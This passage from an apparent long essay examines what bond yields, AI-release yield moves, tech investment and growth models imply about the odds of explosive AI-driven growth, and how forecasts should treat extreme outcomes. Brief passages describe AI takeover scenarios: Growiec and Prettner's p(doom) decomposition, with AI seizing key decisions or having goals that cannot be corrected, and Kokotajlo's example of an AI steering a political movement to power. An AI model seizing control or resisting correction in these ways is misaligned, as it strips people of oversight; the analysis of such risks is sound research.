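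That is much too high, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, people would be about fourteen times as rich, and with θ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth a fourteenth as much to them. A bond buyer therefore almost ignores what the bond would pay after a boom. She treats the boom roughly as a 1 percent chance each year that her bond becomes worthless, and wants about one percentage point of extra interest to make up for it. The correct yield on a thirty-year bond is 3.9 percent.

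The table gives the real yields for several such cases, with the same values of ρ and θ and an equal chance of the event in each year.

| Bond | What investors expect during its life | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 years | Growth of 2% for certain | 3.0% |
| 30 years | 26% chance that 30% growth begins | 3.9% |
| 30 years | 26% chance of human extinction | 4.1% |
| 30 years | 50% chance that 30% growth begins | 5.1% |
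| 10 years | 25% chance that 30% growth begins | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 50% chance that 30% growth begins | 7.6% |

The prospect of extinction would raise real interest rates in nearly the same way as the prospect of a boom, because people have less reason to save if nobody will be left to spend the savings. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either outcome, while low rates would be evidence that they expect neither. Fear of a disaster that left people alive but poor would push rates down, because people would save more for a time when they would need each extra dollar more.

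There is no direct evidence on how fear of extinction affects interest rates, but there is some on how individuals respond to the prospect of an early death. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

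### What the yields allow

The thirty-year real yield in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues compared yields like these with the ones Cotra's timeline implied. They assumed that transformative AI would bring either explosive growth or extinction, and they weighted each outcome by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. The implied yields were substantially higher than the actual ones.

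The table gives a rough idea of the gap. Cotra's timeline gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within thirty years. The yield should have been about 5.1 percent if such AI always started a boom, or about 4.1 percent if it did so only 60 percent of the time, as Davidson thought.

But the same calculation gives a rate of 3 percent even with no chance of transformative AI, also well above 1.6 percent. The simple model's error on ordinary interest rates was therefore larger than the effect of a 26 percent chance of explosive growth.

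The thirty-year real yield had risen to 2.7 percent by May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If investors expect ordinary growth of 2 percent, the baseline yield is 3 percent, which is above the actual yield, so the inferred chance of a boom is zero. If they expect 1 percent, the baseline is 2 percent, and the remaining 0.7 points allow a 20 percent chance of a boom or extinction within thirty years. Both assumptions are reasonable, and Chow and colleagues use 2 percent in their essay and 1 percent in their paper. A difference in expected ordinary growth that most economists would consider minor can therefore move the inferred odds from zero to 20 percent.

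Very short timelines are harder to reconcile with these yields. A 50 percent chance that explosive growth begins within ten years would put the thirty-year yield at 5.4 percent, even with no chance of a boom after that. If ordinary growth were 1 percent, the yield would still be 4.4 percent. Chow and colleagues accordingly make their strongest claim about the next ten years, saying that markets are "decisively rejecting" transformative AI over that period. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

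### Do real rates follow growth?

All of this assumes that interest rates rise with expected growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues argue that most of those studies measured real rates badly, because they took ordinary interest rates and subtracted an estimate of future inflation based on past inflation.

They used inflation-linked bonds instead. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They then extended the test to 89 countries, using professional forecasters' ten-year expectations of inflation and growth and adjusting for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and they tended to rise when those expectations rose. Unexpected bursts of valuable patents, which should raise growth expectations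 without otherwise affecting interest rates, also led to higher real rates.

This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but it comes from economies whose growth rates differed by only a few percentage points. Chow and colleagues note in their essay that real rates in their data never went above 5 percent. They also warn that the observations overlap in time and that growth in the four countries moves together, so there are far fewer independent cases than points on the chart.

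Other forces can easily hide a change of one percentage point. The thirty-year yield rose by more than that between March and December 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. Ageing populations and longer retirements also affect how much people save. A 50 percent chance of a boom within ten years should still be noticeable, but a 20 percent chance within thirty years might not be.

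### Bond yields around AI releases

One way around this problem is to look at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. If a surprisingly good model made investors raise their odds of explosive growth, real yields should rise around its release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that they fall.

One study examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, bond yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

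To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. Using fifteen trading days on each side of a release, they found a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds they tested, so random dates would produce a result this extreme only about 4 percent of the time. With thirty days on each side, the p-value rose to 0.132, which is too high to rule out chance.

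They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). Yields fell clearly around the releases in the first group (p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two periods) but hardly changed around those in the second.

The finding has held up reasonably well. Andrews and Farboodi already reported falling yields in a 2025 version of the paper that covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. But 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025, which makes many of the periods overlap. Removing two or three well-chosen dates can also make the result statistically insignificant.

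In the standard theory, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth, face more uncertainty, or think extinction or unlimited abundance is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that annual chance would add up to 2.9 points.

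That can't be the whole explanation. For the annual chance to fall by 2.9 points, it must have been at least 2.9 percent in late 2022, which means about a 59 percent chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years. The thirty-year yield should then have been above 5 percent, but it was 1.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary government bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so a change in its probability alone would not affect their relative price.

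Investors also seem unlikely to respond to better AI by expecting slower growth. More likely, the theory is missing something, which would weaken the case for treating low interest rates as evidence that explosive growth is unlikely.

### Who receives the gains

The Ramsey rule treats society as a single person who gets richer when the economy grows. But most of the gains from AI might go to people who own shares, while workers' wages fall. Workers who expected this would save more, and if they were the ones buying safe bonds, yields would go down.

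In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the real return on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Alternatively, the gains could go to wealthy households that save most of them, which would also raise the demand for bonds.

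Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, so rates should rise if the future winners want to spend some of their gains now. That depends on whether the winners borrow against their future wealth or put everything they have into AI companies. Chow and colleagues also argue that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit nearly everyone, but an economy can grow that fast while wages fall if machines do the work.

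In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run, and rose around releases of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. This pattern would make sense if investors thought closed models would concentrate the gains from AI and open ones would spread them, but other explanations are possible.

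In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron look instead to the government's finances to explain the same puzzling fall in yields. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise their argument, faster growth would make it easier for the United States to pay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of a rise in rates. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the AI releases, which suggests that the effect was small on those dates.

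The effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar soon loses its value if growth only brings more of the same goods, but even rich people might value it highly and keep saving if growth brings new goods they badly want, such as a treatment for ageing. Chow and colleagues accept that this could keep rates low before a boom, but say it would not do so if investors feared extinction.

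### Could investors be wrong?

Low rates may also mean that investors haven't thought much about AGI. Few bond traders need a view on the economy of 2050, and some may trade well over the next quarter while knowing nothing about AI. Investors' reaction to new models is some evidence that they aren't ignoring AI completely, but they can respond to AI news without considering 30 percent growth.

If investors have overlooked the chance of a boom, someone who expects one should be able to profit by betting that interest rates will rise. For example, if the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 2.7 to 3.7 percent tomorrow, its price would fall by about 25 percent, and anyone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could buy them back for that much less. Chow and colleagues estimate the potential gains in the American government bond market alone at about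 $1 trillion.

The bet pays only if other investors change their minds before the boom arrives. If they don't, the money stays tied up until the trader is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Fund managers would also have to explain years of poor results to their clients. People who expect a boom could spend more now, which would push rates up, but no household can spend enough to move a market that large. So prices can stay wrong for a long time even if some investors know better.

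### Odds from investment spending

Technology companies are making a much more visible bet on AI. A paper by Wachter and Wachter, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in June 2026, uses these companies' spending to estimate how much more productive they think AI has become. Capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The paper puts the total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

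Their argument is that the companies would lose money on this scale of investment unless AI had become much more productive. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. Investment of $155 billion in 2022 would then have been just enough to maintain $620 billion of capital. If the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, and the companies build it at once and then replace what wears out for three years, productivity must have risen by a factor of

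(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

Wachter and Wachter call such a jump a boom. One boom adds just 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because it applies only to the AI sector, which was about 3 percent of the American economy beforehand. But the companies may be planning for further booms, so they assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. The moderate scenario has no further booms, the transformative scenario has one, and the singularity scenario has two.

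| Scenario | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the singularity scenario adds only about 7 percent a year when averaged over seven years. Growth in a single year could be faster, because a boom raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent at once, before companies have added any equipment. If AI made up 19 percent of the economy at the time, GDP would rise by about 18 percent. A boom would cause a year of 30 percent growth in the United States only if AI already made up about a third of the economy.

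The 25 percent for the singularity scenario, which requires two more booms, comes from Wachter and Wachter's assumption of a 50 percent chance of a boom each year, not from market prices. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. With 20 percent a year, the chance of two more booms would be 4 percent.

They do use market prices for the years after 2030. Shares in the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1 percent of their price in May 2026. If investors want a real return of about 8 percent, dividends have to grow by about 7 percent a year. Booms of this size would produce that growth in the AI sector if they had a 4 percent chance of happening each year. This estimate attributes all the dividend growth to AI. If 2 points of it came from the rest of the economy, the annual chance would be about 3 percent. Counting share buybacks, which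 also return money to shareholders, would lower the estimate further.

The estimate of the first boom is also uncertain. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. When they repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor, they still got factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This partly addresses the worry about a race, but not the possibility that all five companies are too optimistic about the technology.

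Their results also make low interest rates less informative about the odds of a boom. Suppose AI makes up the whole economy, and each year has a 4 percent chance of a boom that raises consumption by 93 percent. With the lowest level of risk aversion they consider, the possible boom adds about 2 percentage points to the real interest rate. With the middle level, which they prefer, it adds half a point, and with the highest, less than a tenth of a point. The more people dislike risk, the more they value a bond that still pays if no boom comes, so they may accept a low yield even when they think a boom is quite possible.

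## How should extreme outcomes be handled?

An investor and an economist can have identical forecasts and still arrive at very different numbers. A possible boom may hardly affect what the investor pays for a bond, but it greatly raises the economist's estimate of the average size of the future economy.

### Median, mean growth and mean output

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that output grows by 30 percent a year for the next ten years, and a 90 percent chance that it grows by 2 percent a year. Ten years of boom would make the economy 13.8 times its present size, and ten ordinary years would make it 1.22 times. The mean is

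0.10 × 13.8 + 0.90 × 1.22 = 2.5 times today's output

An economy would reach that size by growing 9.5 percent a year for ten years, but nobody with this forecast expects that growth rate. The table shows other ways to summarise the forecast.

| Summary | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Median growth | 2.0% |
| Mean growth | 4.8% |
| Growth that leads to the mean output after ten years | 9.5% |
| Certain growth that people would find equally good, if θ = 1 | 4.5% |
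| Certain growth that people would find equally good, if θ = 2 | 3.0% |

The last two rows use θ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With a higher θ, people gain less from being fourteen times as rich, so they would give up the gamble for a lower certain rate.

Because growth compounds, mean output is higher than output would be at the mean growth rate. The boom has only a 10 percent probability but contributes more than half of mean output. Over thirty years, mean output would be 264 times today's, equivalent to steady growth of 20 percent a year. With only a 1 percent chance of a thirty-year boom, the equivalent rate would still be almost 12 percent. The longer the horizon, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the growth rate of the fastest case, however unlikely that case is.

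The median has the opposite problem. It stays at 2 percent until the chance of a boom passes 50 percent, then jumps to 30. A budget office estimating tax revenue for a typical year can reasonably use the median, but a reader can't tell from a median of 2 percent whether the forecaster gave a boom no chance or a 49 percent chance. Anyone who wants the odds of explosive growth needs the 10 percent chance of a boom, which doesn't appear in any row of the table.

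### The shape of the curve

Karger and colleagues fitted normal curves to the percentiles people gave, but other curves could fit the same answers. Suppose a forecaster's median for growth is 3.5 percent and her 90th percentile is 6.5 percent. Each of the curves below fits both answers exactly.

| Curve | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3% | Effectively zero |
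| Lognormal | 1.5% | 0.0004% |
| Student t, two degrees of freedom | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Student t, one degree of freedom | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture with a 5% AGI case | 4.9% | 2.5% |

On the normal curve, growth of 30 percent is more than eleven standard deviations above the median, and its probability is about 1 in 10²⁹. The lognormal curve has a longer tail on the high side. A Student t curve looks like a normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails, which get fatter as a number called the degrees of freedom gets smaller.

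The forecaster's two answers give no reason to prefer one curve to another. She put 10 percent of her probability above 6.5 percent growth without saying how it is spread over that range, so her answers fit any chance of explosive growth from zero to almost 10 percent. If an analyst reports a probability of 0.2 percent, that figure comes mostly from the analyst's choice of curve.

Fatter tails can also be unrealistic. The t curve with two degrees of freedom is symmetrical, so it makes a 23 percent fall in output as likely as a 30 percent rise. It also gives about a 1 in 8,500 chance that output falls by more than 100 percent, which is impossible.

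The mixture has a better justification. It assumes a 5 percent chance that AGI leads to growth centred on 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and uses an ordinary normal curve for everything else. Half of the AGI case lies above 30 percent, which gives the 2.5 percent. That number is only as reliable as the 5 percent and the assumed growth, but people can use evidence on AI and economics to argue about both, which is much harder to do with degrees of freedom.

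### Capping answers and taking medians

An analyst caps a set of answers by replacing every answer above a limit with the limit itself. Capping growth at 10 percent in the ten-year example would lower mean growth from 4.8 to 2.8 percent, and mean output from 2.5 to 1.4 times today's.

Taking the median across forecasters removes minority opinions. Suppose nine forecasters give explosive growth a 0.1 percent chance and a tenth gives it 40 percent. The median is 0.1 percent and the mean is 4.1 percent. The tenth forecaster's answer accounts for almost all of the mean, which is a problem if she misread the question, but the median discards anything she knows that the others don't.

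Careless answers are a serious problem when a survey asks about rare events. If one person in a hundred types 300 instead of 3, the mean growth forecast rises by about three percentage points. If 4 percent of respondents pick probabilities at random, with an average of 50 percent, the mean probability will be 2 percent even if everyone else answers zero. That is more than any group in Karger and colleagues' survey gave to growth above 10 percent in its all-things-considered forecast. People also rarely see enough outcomes to learn to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance.

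These are good reasons to distrust an average that depends on a few extreme answers, but weaker reasons to delete those answers, because a careless 40 percent looks the same in the data as a well-argued one. An analyst can ask the respondents who gave extreme answers for their reasons, and publish the result with and without those answers.

Averaging people's percentiles causes a different problem by giving weak and strong evidence equal weight. In the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines two groups of researchers who estimate the same quantity, one from 10 observations and the other from 10,000. Averaging the upper ends of their ranges gives about 0.36, while pooling the data gives about 0.02, because the group with 10,000 observations should get nearly all the weight. He recommends combining the full distributions first and reading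 the percentiles from the result.

Growth forecasters mostly read the same evidence, so pooling their forecasts would narrow the ranges much less than if they had independent evidence. Averaging percentiles can also produce a forecast that nobody holds. If one person's median growth forecast is 2 percent and another's is 20, the average is 11, which both may consider very unlikely. A mixture of their two distributions keeps both views.

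### Models in which output becomes infinite

Some growth models produce extremes that no cap on survey answers can fix. The equation Ord discusses for AI progress has the same form when economists use it for output Y:

increase in Y per year = k × Y^r

If r is 1, output grows exponentially. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output in the equation becomes infinite after 1/(g(r − 1)) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If g is 3 percent and r is 1.5, growth reaches 30 percent after 60 years, when output is 100 times its starting level, and output becomes infinite after 67 years.

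David Roodman's model has a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) reports that the model's median date for infinite world output is 2047. The model's median forecast of output in 2050 is therefore infinite.

The mean fails much sooner. Even a one-in-a-million chance that output has become infinite by some date makes mean output on that date infinite, or undefined if infinity isn't treated as a number. Deleting the simulated runs that have already reached infinity may not help. In the example with an r of 1.5, if the date of infinity is uncertain, some of the remaining runs will be about to reach infinity, and their output is large enough to make the mean infinite anyway. The average of 10,000 simulated runs would still be finite, but it would depend on the most extreme run and would tend to rise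 with more runs instead of settling down.

The usual view is that such an equation fits only until growth meets some limit. Energy or materials, for example, might put a ceiling on output. A ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends mainly on how high the ceiling is. If there is a 10 percent chance of reaching it, a ceiling of 1,000 times today's output makes the mean at least 100 times today's output, and a ceiling of a million times makes it at least 100,000 times.

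The other possible limit is on speed. Ord expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time, which would keep the quantity finite at every date, even without a ceiling. He gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up but the quantity would never become infinite, so rising growth rates alone don't show that an economy is heading for infinite output by some finite date.

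The odds of a year with 30 percent growth depend much less on these limits. In the example, growth passes 30 percent when output is 100 times its starting level, so any ceiling far above that level barely changes the date. A model can therefore give a usable probability of explosive growth even when its mean forecast of output is meaningless.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Mean output can also be infinite even when every possible future has finite output. The t curve with two degrees of freedom from the earlier table gives this result if each growth rate lasts for ten years, although mean growth is only 3.5 percent. If the analyst caps growth at 30 percent, the futures at the cap add only 0.02 times today's output to the mean. At a cap of 100 percent they add 0.14 times, and at a cap of 1,000 percent they add about 33,000 times. Higher growth rates are less probable, but output after ten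 years rises faster than the probability falls.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about disasters in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In his model, future consumption depends on a growth rate that follows a normal curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for their uncertainty about the width, their forecast follows a Student t curve, which has fatter tails than the normal curve.

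He then asked how much people today would give up for one extra unit of consumption in the future. If Y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, the answer is proportional to the average of

e^(−θY)

This expression becomes huge when consumption collapses. With a normal curve, the probability of a collapse falls faster than the expression rises, so the average is finite. With a t curve, the probability falls too slowly, and the average is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the average finite. Weitzman called this kind of result a "dismal theorem".

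The thickness of the tails matters for forecasting because analysts routinely cut off unlikely outcomes to simplify their work. This loses little when the tails are thin, but when they are fat, the omitted outcomes could decide the answer. Weitzman made his answer finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be. The limit is similar to the value economists place on saving a life, but for civilisation as a whole. He accepted that the result would then depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows.

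Nordhaus objects to both halves of the argument. If zero consumption were infinitely bad for people, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, and no society behaves like that. The fat tail also depends on particular statistical assumptions. An upper limit on how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles would remove it, and Nordhaus infers a limit of about 12°C from 400,000 years of ice-core data. Weitzman had expected this reply and argued that, even with a limit on warming, the damage from extreme warming is so uncertain that the possible loss is effectively unlimited.

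Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail has been in practice from output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For ten-year falls in output, he found that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless θ was at least about 4, which is higher than economists usually find. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it can't show how likely extinction is, because the data only cover countries that survived.

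His most practical suggestion is to test whether the best choice stops changing as more extreme outcomes are included. He imagines a city that plans for the worst earthquake expected in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the best building code soon stops changing, the tail doesn't matter much, but if it never does, there is no best code. A growth forecaster can run the same test by raising the cap and checking whether the answer changes. The chance of a 30 percent year stops changing as soon as the cap is above 30 percent, while mean output on the t curve keeps changing however high the cap is set.

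Weitzman's argument doesn't work as well in reverse, to justify giving infinite weight to a boom. When θ is above 1, people's wellbeing has an upper limit however rich they get, so even infinite mean output would bring a finite benefit and couldn't dominate a decision the way losses can.

### Stagnation, collapse and extinction

Stagnation and collapse are easy to include in a growth forecast, because output still has a numerical value. They are also more common than a thin lower tail implies. In Nordhaus's data, 11 percent of country-years were in periods when output per person fell by at least 15 percent, and about 1 percent were in periods when it fell by more than half. Such disasters are much rarer for the world as a whole, because countries seldom collapse at the same time.

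Extinction is different because GDP per person would be undefined, with both output and population at zero. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless includes human extinction as one of five paths in a chart of world GDP per person up to 2050. The chart is still useful for showing how widely predictions about AI differ.

A forecaster can exclude extinction, score it as growth of −100 percent, or report it separately. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of ten years of 30 percent growth, a 10 percent chance of extinction and an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth.

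| Treatment of extinction | Mean growth | Mean output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 5.1% | 2.6 times today's |
| Scored as −100% | −5.4% | 2.4 times today's |

Scoring extinction as −100 percent makes mean growth negative, yet mean output more than doubles. Neither figure is useful. Mean growth of −5.4 percent suggests a depression, which isn't one of the possibilities, and including extinction hardly changes mean output because output can't fall below zero. Excluding extinction gives more sensible numbers, but readers will easily forget that they describe only the futures in which people survive.

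Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, keep extinction as a separate branch. "p(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They split it into four steps: AI that can do all valuable work arrives (p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The total is

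p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover, and perhaps 20 to 30 percent after one that goes well. They think explosive growth requires a takeover because human decisions would otherwise slow everything down. Most of the growth models described so far don't make this strong assumption.

The table uses three of their illustrative settings. The chances of a boom follow from the same four numbers.

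| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Boom that lasts | Boom that ends in doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 7% |

Similar odds of extinction can go with very different odds of a boom, so one can't be inferred from the other. Excluding extinction can also distort the odds of a boom, as the last column shows. In the first row, the chance of a boom at some point is 12.5 percent, but it is only 7.7 percent among futures in which people survive, because the exclusion removes every boom that later ends in extinction. In the third row, the exclusion raises the chance from 72 to 76 percent. A clear report would give the odds of a boom, of extinction, and of both.

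Whether to exclude extinction cases matters less if extinction is unlikely. Growiec and Prettner cite an average Metaculus forecast of a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 points of that from AI. If none of the cases in that 5 percent involved explosive growth, excluding them would raise a 30 percent chance of explosive growth only to 31.6 percent. But the 5 percent may be too low, because forecasters lose no points for ignoring futures in which nobody can score their forecasts.

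Keeping extinction separate also lets readers decide how to weigh it against growth. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for a boom. With growth of 30 percent and future wellbeing discounted at 3 percent a year, the answer depends almost entirely on θ:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
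|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

If θ is 1 or below, wealth can improve wellbeing without limit, so a long enough boom can justify almost any gamble. If θ is above 1, people in an ordinary economy already have most of the wellbeing they could ever get, so they have little to gain by risking it. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which matches most estimates of how individuals treat risk. They admit that nobody knows whether attitudes to personal risk are a good guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

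### Would GDP register the change?

Even if a forecaster handles the tails well, GDP may be a poor measure of an economy that AI has transformed. To adjust GDP for price changes, statisticians must choose which year's prices to use. This choice normally has little effect on measured growth, but when price changes are very large, it can largely determine the result.

Suppose people spend half their money on legal advice and half on care. AI then makes legal advice a thousand times cheaper and people use a hundred times as much of it, while the price and quantity of care stay the same. Output grows about 50-fold when measured at the old prices but only 10 percent at the new ones, because the extra legal advice is now almost free and counts for little. American statisticians take the geometric average of the two results, which gives a rise of more than sevenfold. They update the prices each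 year, so the official figure would also depend on how quickly the change happened.

New goods are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare against. Statisticians can't directly measure how much richer a treatment for ageing would make people, for example. If the treatment were cheap, it might add very little to GDP, even though people would have paid most of their income for it. A free AI doctor that replaced a paid human one could lower measured spending. In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, one reader argues that economists can compare prices over long periods only because people themselves have changed so little, and that technologies that alter human bodies and minds could make such comparisons impossible.

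Kokotajlo's complaint is different. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, and he argues that it could easily come before GDP speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be able to guide a political movement to power. Replacing workers across the world also takes factories, robots and years of competition with established firms. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret, in which case those systems would add nothing to the market economy.

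He also describes a case in which firms need years to put new inventions to use while AI research advances rapidly. World growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period near 30 percent in between. A question about the first year above 30 percent would record the jump correctly but would give no warning of it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. He thinks most of it was decided by 1700, before world growth visibly accelerated. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that population growth had already picked up by then, and that the GDP of individual countries is a better guide than the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that growth would probably speed up first in a few leading countries, but thought most of his argument applied to their GDP too.

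The AI researcher Paul Christiano was also unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop and sell AI products much faster than they did earlier technologies. The disagreement is partly about timing, which evidence could settle. GDP should respond before much more capable systems appear if useful AI products spread within months, but it may not if they take years.

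Regulation could keep GDP from reflecting AI's abilities for longer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, considers a case where governments block AI from improving housing or medicine, so that very capable systems exist without making everyone rich. Low growth would then measure living standards accurately but understate AI's abilities. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay forecast growth and AI's other effects separately for the following ten years. He gave about an 80 percent chance that language models would not push annual growth above 20 percent, and the same chance that AI persuasion would become a serious problem.

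## How much should economic history count against the models?

People who distrust models of explosive growth usually appeal to the history of gross world product, which, whatever its faults, has a longer record than almost any other measure of the economy. That record supports two readings, which lead to very different forecasts for 2100.

### Steady growth or acceleration

People who expect steady growth extend the trend of 2 percent annual growth in American income per person, which only the Great Depression has seriously interrupted since 1870. Economists watch the United States because it is near the frontier, where growth depends on new technology. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by copying existing technology. As they catch up and population growth slows, world growth should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term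 changes in the growth rate*, calls this a reasonable forecast, then tests it against a much longer record.

Over that longer record, growth sped up. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The one after it took 20 years, and the next has taken even longer.

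Davidson relies more on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better. For more distant dates, he gives increasing weight to the evidence of acceleration, which comes from a longer data series.

### Roodman's random model

Roodman turned the acceleration into a probability distribution. In his model, growth depends on how large the economy already is:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

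Here Y is world output, s reflects how much people invest, and δ is a small constant for wear and tear. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B were zero, growth would be steady on average. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains the mechanism with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, equipment and skill, and the better technology makes each unit twice as productive. People can then invest four times as much, so the next generation adds four units of everything instead of one. That triples all four, from two units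 to six, and raises output from 4 to 36.

The random shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure allows for bad luck and imprecise estimates, but it assumes the equation has the right form.

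The ancient data are poor. Roodman uses error margins of 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. For most dates before 1500, he had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although incomes in Europe probably rose. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who appears to be Roodman concedes that with data this bad, "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal debate. Still, when Roodman shifted the old figures up or down by their error margins, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

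### The slowdown since 1960

Recent data are a bigger problem for the model than ancient data. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. Observations since 1960 fall low in the range because growth has not accelerated as the model predicted.

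The predicted date also keeps moving later. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date for infinite output from 2031 to 2047, a delay of sixteen years for nineteen years of added data. An older forecast of this kind has done worse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

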